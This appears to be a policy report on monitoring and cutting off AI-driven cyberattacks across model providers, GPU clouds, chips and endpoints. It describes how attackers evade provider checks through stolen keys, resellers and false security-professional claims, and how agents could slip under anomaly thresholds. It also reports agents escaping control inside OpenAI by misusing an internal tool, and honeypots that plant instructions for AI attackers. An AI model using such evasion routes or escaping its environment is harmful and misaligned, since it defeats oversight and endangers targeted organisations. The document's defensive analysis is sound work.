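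Claude did most of the hands-on work. Dragos, as quoted by Smart Water Magazine, calls it the "primary technical executor" and says that OpenAI's GPT models analysed information and produced structured text in Spanish. But TechBriefly's *195 million Mexican taxpayer records exposed in Claude driven breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and said its tools had refused to comply. Both accounts could be true if, for example, OpenAI's models refused open requests for help with hacking but accepted requests that looked like routine data analysis.

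Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite this case and argue that once attackers spread their work over several models and vendors, no single observer will have enough data to detect attacks reliably. The argument fits OpenAI's position better than Anthropic's. A company that receives only extracts to summarise in Spanish may be unable to tell that an attacker stole them using another company's model. Anthropic had thousands of attack commands passing through its own service. According to the press report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude had also warned the user about malicious intent before complying.

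According to the same report, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which suggests that Gambit's discovery prompted at least part of the response. If Live Science's dates are right, the campaign had ended by the time Gambit found the materials, and any bans that followed came too late to prevent the thefts. Better use of its own signals might have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI's data would have. Cooperation would still have helped with the cut-off, because a ban at one company leaves the attacker's account at the other open.

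### Where the provider's view breaks down

Identity checks don't catch attackers who use stolen API keys, because the provider's records show only the keys' innocent owners. In spring 2026, GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and its requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic counted 42 targets, at least 14 of which the attacker breached. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A change in the account's activity may be the provider's only sign of misuse, and it is a weak sign if the owner's normal work is varied.

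When a user buys access through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's account, and only the reseller may know who sent a particular request. Fraudulent resellers make users even harder to trace by using stolen keys and sessions, replacing each one as its allowance runs out. One fraudulent reseller, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model without telling them and stole their Anthropic credentials. Those requests never reached Anthropic, so it could not have monitored them.

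Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs or arrange for no retention at all. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. Without retained records, a classifier can still examine each request as it passes through, but the provider can't later reconstruct how an attack began. By the end of a campaign lasting two and a half months, a 30-day log would no longer cover the start unless an early alarm had led someone to save the records. Customers that handle medical or legal information have good reasons for wanting short retention, and privacy law may require it.

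With open-weight models, monitoring is left to whoever hosts them. Ansari points out that a separate classifier, a rate limit or an account suspension doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it still works after someone has retrained the model to stop refusing. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* underrates what a host could do when it argues that GTG-1002 was discovered and stopped only because the hackers had chosen a proprietary model. In practice, much depends on whether the host has installed these controls and has anyone to respond to the alerts. A small company that rents out open models may have no investigators.

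### How ready the controls are

Ansari identifies twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. Six monitor what a system does, seven help verify that the records are true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | At least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially | 15, including request tracing, output filters, rate limits and suspension |
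| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2: logs of which parts of a model a request activates; proof that a model ran in a protected hardware environment |
| Requires research and development | Key components are missing, for perhaps five to ten years | 2: mathematical proof of which model produced an output; hardware-backed certificates for each output |
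| Speculative | Only an academic concept exists | 1: monitoring of power and cost for each request |

The fifteen mechanisms in the top row are "currently deployable" in the sense that their commercial building blocks exist, which doesn't show that they stop attackers. Ansari therefore also rates every mechanism against opponents with low, medium and high capability in four roles. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against an ordinary user with low capability, six against a user with medium capability, and three against a highly capable user, such as an intelligence service.

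No mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer, meaning a state that operates the service on which the model runs. Proof from protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits give partial protection, and the other seventeen mechanisms are inadequate. This result mostly follows from the definition, since a commercial provider's logs and filters can't reach a model that a state runs on its own computers. State hackers who use a commercial account are users, not deployers, so the result doesn't mean that providers are helpless against them. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, GTG-1002 was a highly capable user in Ansari's terms, and the relevant figure is the one for such users, three out of twenty.

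These ratings are Ansari's own judgements, based on research papers and vendors' documentation rather than tests. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports an agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) of 0.74 when small disagreements count for less than large ones, and 0.53 when all count equally. With only seven mechanisms, neither number is very reliable. The check also covered only readiness, so the adversary ratings, which matter more for stopping attacks, are Ansari's judgement alone.

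The evidence also comes from four of the largest vendors, so it provides little information about smaller hosts, which may not have installed the same technology even where it is available.

### Wider access for vetted defenders

Filters based only on the content of a request will keep blocking defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse a break-in to its own systems. Under tiered access, the provider checks a person or organisation in advance, records the approval, and allows that account to do some of the security work it blocks for everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are programmes of this general kind.

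Tiered access would have addressed the main lie in GTG-1002, where the operators only had to tell the model that they were security professionals. The model should give such a claim no weight until the provider has verified it. The provider can also apply stricter filters to ordinary accounts, because defenders who are blocked can apply for verified access.

Approved accounts, however, become more valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that attackers have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One of them, GTG-50020, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. It tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, and later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Approved accounts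 therefore need better key protection and closer monitoring than ordinary ones. Google already requires customers to consent explicitly to additional terms before using certain powerful models.

Vetting also favours organisations that can easily document their work. A large security firm can produce references and contracts, while an independent researcher or the only IT employee at a small hospital may struggle to show that their work is legitimate. Yet the intruder who claimed to have collected bug bounties from two of its victims might have had a convincing record to show.

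A narrower form of approval could reduce this risk. All four vendors that Ansari examined offer ways to restrict which actions an agent may take and with what inputs. A provider could use such rules to let an approved tester attack only named systems and block commands aimed at anything else. Someone would still have to confirm with the systems' owners that they had agreed to the test.

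## Monitoring and cut-off in rented cloud GPUs and in the chips themselves

An attacker who rents GPUs and installs an open-weight model avoids every check an inference provider might run, because no inference provider handles the prompts. The company that owns the GPUs can still switch them off, but it has difficulty knowing when to, since it normally sees only who rents a machine, how heavily the machine is used and where its traffic goes.

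### What a GPU provider can see from outside

Suppose a customer rents an eight-GPU server for a week, loads an open-weight model and connects an agent to it. The cloud provider has the customer's account details, payment method and login addresses, and knows how many GPUs the customer requested and when the rental started. None of this is unusual, because start-ups and university groups rent the same kind of server for similar periods.

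Network records are more informative. The provider carries the server's traffic, so it can log addresses, times and volumes even when it cannot read the contents. A very large download in the first hour from a site that hosts open-weight models suggests that the customer is installing one. What the provider can detect after that depends largely on where the agent runs its tools. If they run on the rented server, a network scan appears as a burst of short connections to many addresses, which ordinary monitoring can pick up. If they run on a separate machine, the GPU server only exchanges encrypted text with that machine, as a chatbot's server would. The suspicious connections then come from the separate machine, and the company hosting it has no reason to know that a GPU server elsewhere is directing them.

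The provider can also measure power draw and temperature through the server's management hardware, whatever software the customer has installed. Processor utilisation, the share of time the chips are busy, is harder to collect when the customer controls the whole machine, because the software that reads it may be the customer's own.

### Telling training from inference

Interest in these signals comes partly from attempts to regulate the training of large models. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider helping to enforce such a threshold would need to recognise training without reading the customer's files. Ansari points out that neither this threshold nor the 10²⁶ one in a since-revoked US executive order covers inference.

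Training and inference tend to look different from outside. In a large training run, many chips work through the same steps together and exchange large amounts of data after each one, so power use and internal traffic rise and fall in a regular pattern for days or weeks. Inference load follows demand, so a server may be idle between requests. It processes each prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then produces the answer token by token, at a pace that depends more on how fast it can read its memory than on how fast it can compute.

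Researchers have tried to recognise workloads from such records. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang and colleagues released labelled monitoring logs from a university cluster so that others could try to identify neural networks from their use of processors and memory. The kinds of network were known and the users had little reason to disguise their work, so a high score would not show that the method works on a commercial cloud, where a customer may run several jobs at once or want to hide them. Some jobs also combine training and inference. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model on its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts requires a great deal of inference.

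Even a perfect classifier of chip activity would not find the attacker, because the chips do much the same work whether the model is writing a command to break into a server or repair it. Looking for the pauses when an agent waits for a tool doesn't help much either, since coding assistants pause for the same reason.

Workload data is more useful once the provider has another reason for suspicion. If a victim reports an attack from an address the provider rents out, records of load and traffic can help the provider work out which of the customer's machines were active at the time and whether the activity stopped after a cut-off. A sudden jump in GPU use on an account that normally hosts a website may also mean somebody has stolen the account's credentials.

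### Confidential computing and attestation

A provider can usually find a way to inspect the memory of a server it owns, even if its contract forbids this. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features designed to prevent such inspection. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) with keys that the provider's software cannot obtain. GPUs with the same feature encrypt data passing between them and the main processor, and block the provider's software from reading the data they hold.

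Hospitals and banks want this protection because it lets them use rented hardware without exposing patients' or customers' records to its owner. It also hides prompts, outputs and model weights from a provider looking for an attack, and may remove some of the detailed performance counters. The provider still knows who is paying, how much power the server draws and which addresses the server contacts, and can turn the machine off.

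Attestation could give providers back some of the visibility that encryption removes. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs a report containing that fingerprint. Anyone who trusts the chip maker's signature can compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. A provider could require customers who want large confidential machines to run an approved inference program that includes a misuse classifier. The report would show that the classifier was present without revealing any prompts.

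This works only if the approved program controls everything that matters. A fingerprint of the operating system does not cover a model loaded an hour later unless the approved software measures that too. The agent program and its tools may be running on another machine that produces no report. An approved program with no classifier could serve an attacker as readily as any other user. Ansari rates this kind of attestation as near-term rather than deployable now. Requiring it would exclude customers who write their own inference software, including many researchers.

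### Identity checks on people who rent computing power

Since a GPU provider sees so little of what its customers do, it has more reason to check who they are. Large cloud companies usually ask new customers for a payment card and contact details, and make them request permission before renting the most powerful GPUs. Customers who reserve whole clusters negotiate contracts, which reveal more about them. Some smaller rental services accept cryptocurrency and ask for little other information.

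Ansari cites proposals to regulate cloud companies like banks under money-laundering rules, requiring them to keep records, verify customers and enforce restrictions. Such checks suit training better than inference, because training customers tend to be large and commit to long jobs, while inference consists of many small automated requests. An attacker renting one GPU server falls in between, because the provider can attach a name to the rental agreement, but the order is too small to attract the scrutiny that a cluster would.

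On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require companies selling infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage and networking, to check their customers. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) lists the minimum information they would have to collect: name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Providers would certify their programmes to the government every year. They would also be responsible for their foreign resellers and have to end the relationship if necessary. Commerce could exempt a company that had adopted good security practices.

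Under the proposal, the Commerce Department could also prohibit or restrict access by particular foreign customers, or by customers in particular foreign jurisdictions, according to the law firm Blank Rome.

Providers would also have to report to the government any foreign customers training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that this duty would apply if a provider was aware of a high probability of such training, so it could not protect itself by choosing not to investigate. But an attacker who only downloads and runs a finished model would not trigger a report, because that involves no training.

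For cyberattacks, the identity checks matter more than the training reports. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of IaaS was broad enough to include proxy services, content delivery networks and domain name resolution. The checks could therefore apply to the companies that carry an attacker's traffic as well as the one that rents out the GPUs. They were aimed at foreign customers, but a provider has to check everyone to some extent to tell who is foreign.

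The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. There is no clear sign that Commerce has finalised or withdrawn it since then. The rule rested on two executive orders, and the later one, on AI, has been revoked. The earlier one, from January 2021, directs Commerce to propose KYC requirements for infrastructure providers, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Commerce could presumably still use that order to finalise the identity-check requirements.

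### Export controls and their different target

The US government has since expanded KYC requirements through export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient using rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. A much broader rule followed in November, with an effective date of 19 November according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

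The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other listed countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of the foreign data centre's KYC checks, including who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that suppliers may need to find out about their customers' customers, which would make it harder to hide behind a reseller. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence.

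The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that US export rules use for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a TechCrunch estimate, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A server with eight of these chips can run many open-weight models but has only about 1% of that capacity. Whether the rule applies also depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters and who owns it. How the chips are used matters to some extent. The Vanguard USA reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and Jones Day notes that the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from those companies rather than to catch attackers. It may produce ownership records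 that investigators could use later, but it would not flag a criminal in an unlisted country who rents one server.

The change is legally unsettled too. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. On 18 November, after BIS had already acted without the bill, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described the bill as proposed. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

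### Stopping a rented machine

A GPU provider that has decided to act can choose between measures that differ in how fast they work, what evidence they preserve and who else they affect.

| Action | Effect on the attack | Effect on evidence | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend credentials | Blocks new rentals and changes; machines already running may continue | Preserves memory and disks | None, unless they share the account |
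| Throttle processors or network | Slows the model or its traffic | Preserves memory and disks, and allows more observation | Little, if the provider can limit one machine |
| Isolate from the network | Cuts the machine off from tools and targets elsewhere | Preserves memory at first, though software inside can still delete files | None directly, apart from users of the customer's services |
| Stop the virtual machine | Stops the model and any program on that machine | Loses memory and sometimes temporary disks | None directly, apart from users of the customer's services |
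| Cut power to a cluster | Stops everything on the cluster | Loses all memory and may damage files that programs were writing | Stops everyone's work on the cluster |

Suspending credentials may not stop an attack completely. A credential lets its holder start machines, copy data or change settings, but a server that is already running doesn't normally check whether its owner can still log in. Temporary credentials issued before the suspension may also stay valid until they expire, unless the provider cancels them separately.

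Customers can prepare to cut off individual agents. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert advises them to give each agent workload its own identity, so they can revoke its access without disturbing the others. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so an agent loses access unless someone renews them. Both measures suit a company that wants to restrain its own agents, but an attacker who controls the whole account can issue new credentials until the provider closes it.

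Network isolation is often the best first step, because it cuts the model off from the attack machine while leaving the rented machine's memory intact. That memory may hold the agent's goal, its record of the attack and the passwords it has stolen, all of which may never be written to disk. The provider can then copy the disks and, if its systems allow, the memory before stopping the machine. Standard snapshots may not include GPU memory. On a confidential machine, a copy of the memory would be encrypted, so investigators would have to rely on disks, network logs and the customer's cooperation.

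The provider must do this quickly, because an agent program running on the isolated server may respond to the lost connection by deleting files or starting again with different tools. If the agent is still doing serious damage through a connection the provider can't cut off, stopping the machine at once may be worth the loss of evidence.

Cutting power to a whole cluster makes sense mainly when the provider has lost control of the systems that manage it and can no longer trust that a command to stop one machine will work. This risk isn't purely theoretical, since agents gained full control of an underlying machine inside OpenAI in July 2026. The machines may restart with the same compromised software after a power cut, so the provider has to rebuild them before returning them to service.

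These measures work only on the provider's own hardware. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal off switch for AI agents would be nearly impossible today, and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

### Monitoring from a separate processor

An agent that takes over a server might disable the software meant to monitor or stop it. Cloud companies can reduce this risk by putting those controls on separate hardware.

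Amazon's Nitro system, introduced in 2017, moves networking, storage and management from a server's main processor to separate cards. Amazon can therefore isolate or stop a customer's virtual machine without relying on any software inside it. Amazon also says that Nitro gives its staff no way to log into the servers or read customers' memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine those claims. If the claims are right, Nitro makes cut-off more dependable but also keeps Amazon from reading an attacker's prompts.

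Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, defended this general approach in a blog post on 23 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort behind the ordinary brakes and steering. He argued that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. That would limit the damage from an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it would do little to stop a customer who rents a server to attack others and gives the agent every permission the account has.

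Nvidia takes the separation further and also inspects content. On 28 September 2026 it launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control* (2026) describes as a reference design that partners can turn into products. One part, OpenShell, is open-source software that confines an agent and controls which files, networks and tools it can use. The other, Sentry, runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic.

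In NVIDIA's (2026) description of Sentry, the agent program runs on an ordinary processor, and BlueField-4 sits on its only path to the model. When the agent sends a request, Sentry decrypts it, checks it against the operator's rules and either forwards or blocks it. Sentry can also read the memory of the agent's environment from outside to check that only approved programs are running there. Specialised AI models look for changes in the agent's behaviour, either before a message goes through or while traffic continues. Sentry keeps its records on BlueField-4, where the agent should not be able to alter them.

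Nvidia claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. This figure measures how fast the system can enforce a decision, not how long it takes to recognise an attack. After OpenAI's alert of 27 June, staff chose to let the run continue, so faster containment would have helped only if the system had been set to act without them.

The rules matter just as much. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, notes that the operator decides what an agent may do, and that it is unclear whether Sentry can reliably detect everything undesirable. OpenAI's agents got out partly by misusing an internal tool for installing software, which they had a legitimate reason to contact. A rule allowing traffic to that tool would have allowed some of the misuse. Reading the messages might have exposed the misuse, if the system had recognised them as a problem.

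Sentry fits a company supervising its own agents much better than a GPU provider supervising its customers' agents. It needs to sit between the agent and the model, but a tenant who controls a whole server can run both on the same machine. It also has to decrypt the traffic, which customers of confidential computing pay to avoid. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* uses the popular name in its headline but describes Sentry in the text as a safety net, not a universal off switch.

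### Off-switches built into AI chips

All the measures so far work only if a cooperative company controls the hardware. If someone has stolen the chips or moved them to a secret data centre, nobody outside can stop the machines or cut their power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that stops working unless somebody keeps authorising it. The holder of the chips could block a remote "off" command by disconnecting them from the internet and shielding them from radio signals, but a chip designed this way would eventually stop without a connection.

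Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. The authorisation procedure has four steps:

1. The block generates a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip sends the number to the authorising body, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the body approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
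4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it matches, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. Once a licence raises it, each operation lowers it by one. Whenever it is at zero, the block doesn't do its part of the chip's work. An old licence won't restart the block, because its signature was made for a different random number.

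The large number of blocks is the main defence against tampering. An attacker would have to defeat most of several thousand separate circuits, rather than one, without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. The blocks would take up little chip area. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors for each block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. He also suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough could not unlock the whole chip.

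Petrie mainly considers a secret non-state project with perhaps a billion dollars that is trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government with physical access to the chips is a more ambitious goal. Petrie's analysis of these threats is theoretical and does not report tests of a manufactured chip.

The switch also would not help soon, because new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and then more time to replace what is already in use. Chips sold without security blocks would keep running. Petrie earlier proposed an alternative that could be deployed sooner because it uses security hardware already in chips, but he considers it more vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

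### How long a chip keeps running

The delay between a decision to stop a chip and the moment it stops depends on the length of the chip's licence, *L*. Suppose the chip is in constant use, receives each new licence just as the old one runs out, and holds no spare ones. If the authorising body decides at a random moment not to renew, the chip keeps running until its current licence expires. The time remaining is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *L*, so the average delay is *L*/2 and the longest is *L*.

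| Licence length | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |

Petrie mostly assumes daily licences, with monthly ones for the blocks that use no cryptography. On a chip that mixes the two, the daily blocks would determine the delay before cut-off, since the chip fails as soon as some of its essential operations stop. The monthly blocks would matter only if someone had defeated the daily ones.

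These figures are too low for a chip that is often idle, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. A chip that works half the time would take 14 calendar days to use up a seven-day licence, so it would keep running for an average of seven days after a cut-off. Unused allowance would also build up if the authorising body sent a new licence every week regardless of use, so the body would have to cap the allowance or issue new licences only as chips used up the old ones.

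Even a one-day licence could expire too late to stop an intrusion. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrative access in less than 13 hours, and one ShinyHunters affiliate did so in about three hours. A chip off-switch would be more useful against a campaign that lasts weeks, or against an agent that has acquired its own hardware. If a cooperative owner can reach the machine, cutting its power is quicker than waiting for the licence to expire. Cutting the power would also reset the chip's allowance to zero, so it could not resume work without a new licence.

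Shorter licences are more likely to stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. If a storm or a cyberattack cuts off communication with the authorising body for two days, chips with one-day licences stop. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last long enough for communication to be restored, perhaps several days, and other ways of delivering them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. Each day added to the licence to protect against outages adds half a day to the average time a shutdown takes.

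### Nvidia's objections to built-in switches

Nvidia opposes building such controls into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. At the time, US lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about alleged backdoors. Reber cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read protected communications and turned out to have security weaknesses. He considered features for finding or wiping a lost phone different because the phone's owner controls them.

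Petrie's design partly addresses the security objection. It has no secret command that turns chips off and stores no secret key in its main security blocks. Someone who stole the authorising body's key could use it to keep chips running, but not to shut down anyone else's. To reduce the risk of theft, Petrie would require several independent parties to approve licences jointly and use different keys for different batches of chips. Auditors would inspect the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

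The reply is less convincing about dependence. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie wants backups in several places. A design fault in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work, and a manufacturer can't repair a circuit with a software update. Every buyer of the chips would face these risks, while the benefit would come mainly from the few chips that are stolen, diverted or misused.

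Reber's comparison with phones shows a disagreement about what an off-switch is for. Owner control is a sensible safeguard against theft or an agent that the owner wants to stop. Sentry follows that principle by letting the operator set its rules. But owner control does not protect against an owner who is the attacker, which is the case an embedded off-switch is meant for. A foreign hospital or government might still refuse to buy a chip that needs regular permission from Washington. Requiring approval from several countries could make the chip more acceptable, but each additional country could also withhold approval for reasons unrelated to safety.

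## Detection and isolation on endpoints and networks

Until chips with built-in off-switches exist, outsiders have no direct way to shut down a model running on an attacker's own machines. But the attack still has to reach other people's computers, run commands on them and carry data away. The owners of those computers, and of the networks between them, can see this activity wherever the model runs, and can stop some of it. They are usually the only line of defence when the attacker owns the hardware, and a second line behind the provider when the attacker uses a commercial model.

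When attackers run a model on a hijacked computer, defenders get an extra chance to detect the attack, because that computer is also a victim's endpoint. A GPU server that downloads hundreds of gigabytes of model weights and starts working around the clock should look odd to its owner. A hijacked laptop that only runs the agent program or relays traffic is harder to spot, since neither task needs much computing power.

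### What endpoint software records

Companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers to record what programs do. The software typically logs each program that starts, the command that started it, the files it changes, its network connections, and any setting that would make it start again after a reboot. It sends these records to a central server, which compares them across machines.

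Some alarms come from rules, such as one that triggers when a word processor starts a command shell and the shell then downloads a program. Each step can be innocent, but opening an ordinary document rarely causes the whole sequence. Rules are easy to check, but they only cover patterns that somebody has thought of.

Other alarms come from anomaly scores, which measure how far activity departs from normal. Suppose an accountant's laptop contacts an average of 5 internal servers an hour, with a standard deviation of 2. An hour in which it contacts 40 servers is 17.5 standard deviations above the average. If the alarm threshold is 4 standard deviations, contacting 13 servers in an hour reaches it. An intruder that contacts 8 scores only 1.5 and raises no alarm. A lower threshold would catch the intruder but would also raise false alarms during many of the accountant's busier hours.

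Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to stay below such thresholds and to blend in with the AI agents that companies use for their own IT administration. Human intruders develop habits that defenders learn to recognise, whereas an agent can easily vary its methods. Early research has found recognisable patterns in agents' network traffic and in the code they submit to GitHub, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues think such patterns will be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks and won't last as long. This is a forecast, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were conspicuous.

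EDR also has gaps in coverage. Many routers, cameras and industrial controllers can't run it, so their owners have to rely on network logs.

### Why behaviour outlasts fingerprints

The quickest way to recognise known malware is by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. In 2013, the security researcher David Bianco created the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks hashes and other clues by how much trouble attackers have when defenders block them. An AI agent that writes its own tools alters some levels of the pyramid more than others.

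| Clue | Example | Effort to change it, in Bianco's ranking | With an agent that rewrites its tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Fingerprint of one version of a program | Trivial | Changes at every rewrite |
| IP address | Server that receives stolen files | Easy | The agent can move to another machine without waiting for a person |
| Domain name | Name that the malware looks up | Simple | The agent may be able to register another |
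| Network and host artefacts | Distinctive file name or request format | Annoying | Often changes at a rewrite |
| Tools | A particular password stealer | Challenging | The agent can write a replacement |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Using one machine's stolen passwords to enter the next | Tough | Changes least, because the goal requires some of these steps |

The largest change is in the tools row. Replacing a good tool used to take a human group weeks, so a defender who learnt to recognise the tool could rely on that detection for some time. An agent can shorten that work considerably. It still has to find accounts, move between machines, collect data and send it out, and defenders can watch for those steps whatever program performs them.

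Google's threat intelligence team documented an early example of such rewriting, PROMPTFLUX, in 2025. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the malware uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. A defender who receives a new list of bad hashes once a day could be up to 24 versions behind. Google considered the malware experimental and saw no sign that it could yet compromise a victim's network. The rewriting also creates a detectable behaviour, because defenders can write a rule to flag an unfamiliar program that contacts a model service every hour.

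### LAMEHUG: an infected laptop and a hosted model

LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented in 2025, reached real victims as an email attachment disguised as an official document. When someone opened the attachment, the malware used Hugging Face's hosted service to send written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model returned Windows commands, which the malware ran to list the computer's hardware, running programs and network connections. The malware then copied office documents and PDFs from common folders and sent them to the attackers.

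Endpoint software on the laptop could record an unknown program starting from an attachment, contacting a model service, running a burst of inventory commands and opening many documents. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, received only a request for commands that an IT administrator might also want. The laptop therefore provided much stronger evidence of an attack, but Hugging Face could refuse requests from every infected machine at once.

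Revoking one access key would not have cut the malware off from Hugging Face, because it carried many. The security firm SentinelLabs counted 284 Hugging Face keys in the samples it examined. Anyone who extracted the keys could have passed them to Hugging Face, which could then have cancelled them all.

LAMEHUG was not an agent, because its instructions to the model were fixed in advance and it did not use the results to choose its next step. The attackers could have written the same commands into the malware, so the model mostly served to vary them. An agent that depends on the model for each decision would lose much more capability if its connection to the model failed.

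### Decoys that agents read

When an AI agent runs a command, the output becomes part of its model's next prompt, so defenders control some of what an attacking model reads. They can take advantage of this with honeypots, which are decoy machines or accounts that no legitimate user needs, and honeytokens, which are fake passwords or keys left where an intruder might find them. Any access to either is worth investigating, although a company's own security scanner can set off the same alarm.

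*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a honeypot that Palisade Research used to look for AI agents among ordinary attackers. The server appeared to accept remote logins and displayed text containing planted instructions. A language model may follow these instructions, whereas a simple script ignores them. Because a curious person may follow them too, the researchers also measured how quickly the visitor answered. A correct response within a second or two suggested a model.

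Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and 8 potential agents, or roughly one per million attempts. This is a weak estimate of how common agents were, because the total counts attempts rather than attackers, and a single script can make thousands. An easily guessed login also attracts a lot of crude automated traffic, and the test would miss any agent that ignored the planted instructions or paused before answering.

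It is also out of date. By November 2026, the cybersecurity company Infrawatch had found 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running agent-based attack frameworks such as ARTEX and PentAGI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. These frameworks began as tools for legitimate testers, so the count includes an unknown number of lawful users.

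Other experiments have examined whether decoys distract an attacker who is already inside a network. Singer and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University, built Perry, a system for testing combinations of attackers, decoys and network layouts. They used it to run 55 scenarios on emulated networks built from virtual machines. LLM-based attackers reportedly spent about 90% of their commands on decoys.

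That would give a defender many opportunities to notice the attack, but the share of wasted commands does not measure how often attacks succeed. An agent that wastes 180 of 200 commands may still be able to steal a database with the other 20. The result also depends on how many decoys the network has, how convincing they are, and whether the attacker expects them. Real networks have staff, maintenance scripts and old equipment that an emulation may leave out, and operators can instruct newer agents to check for decoys.

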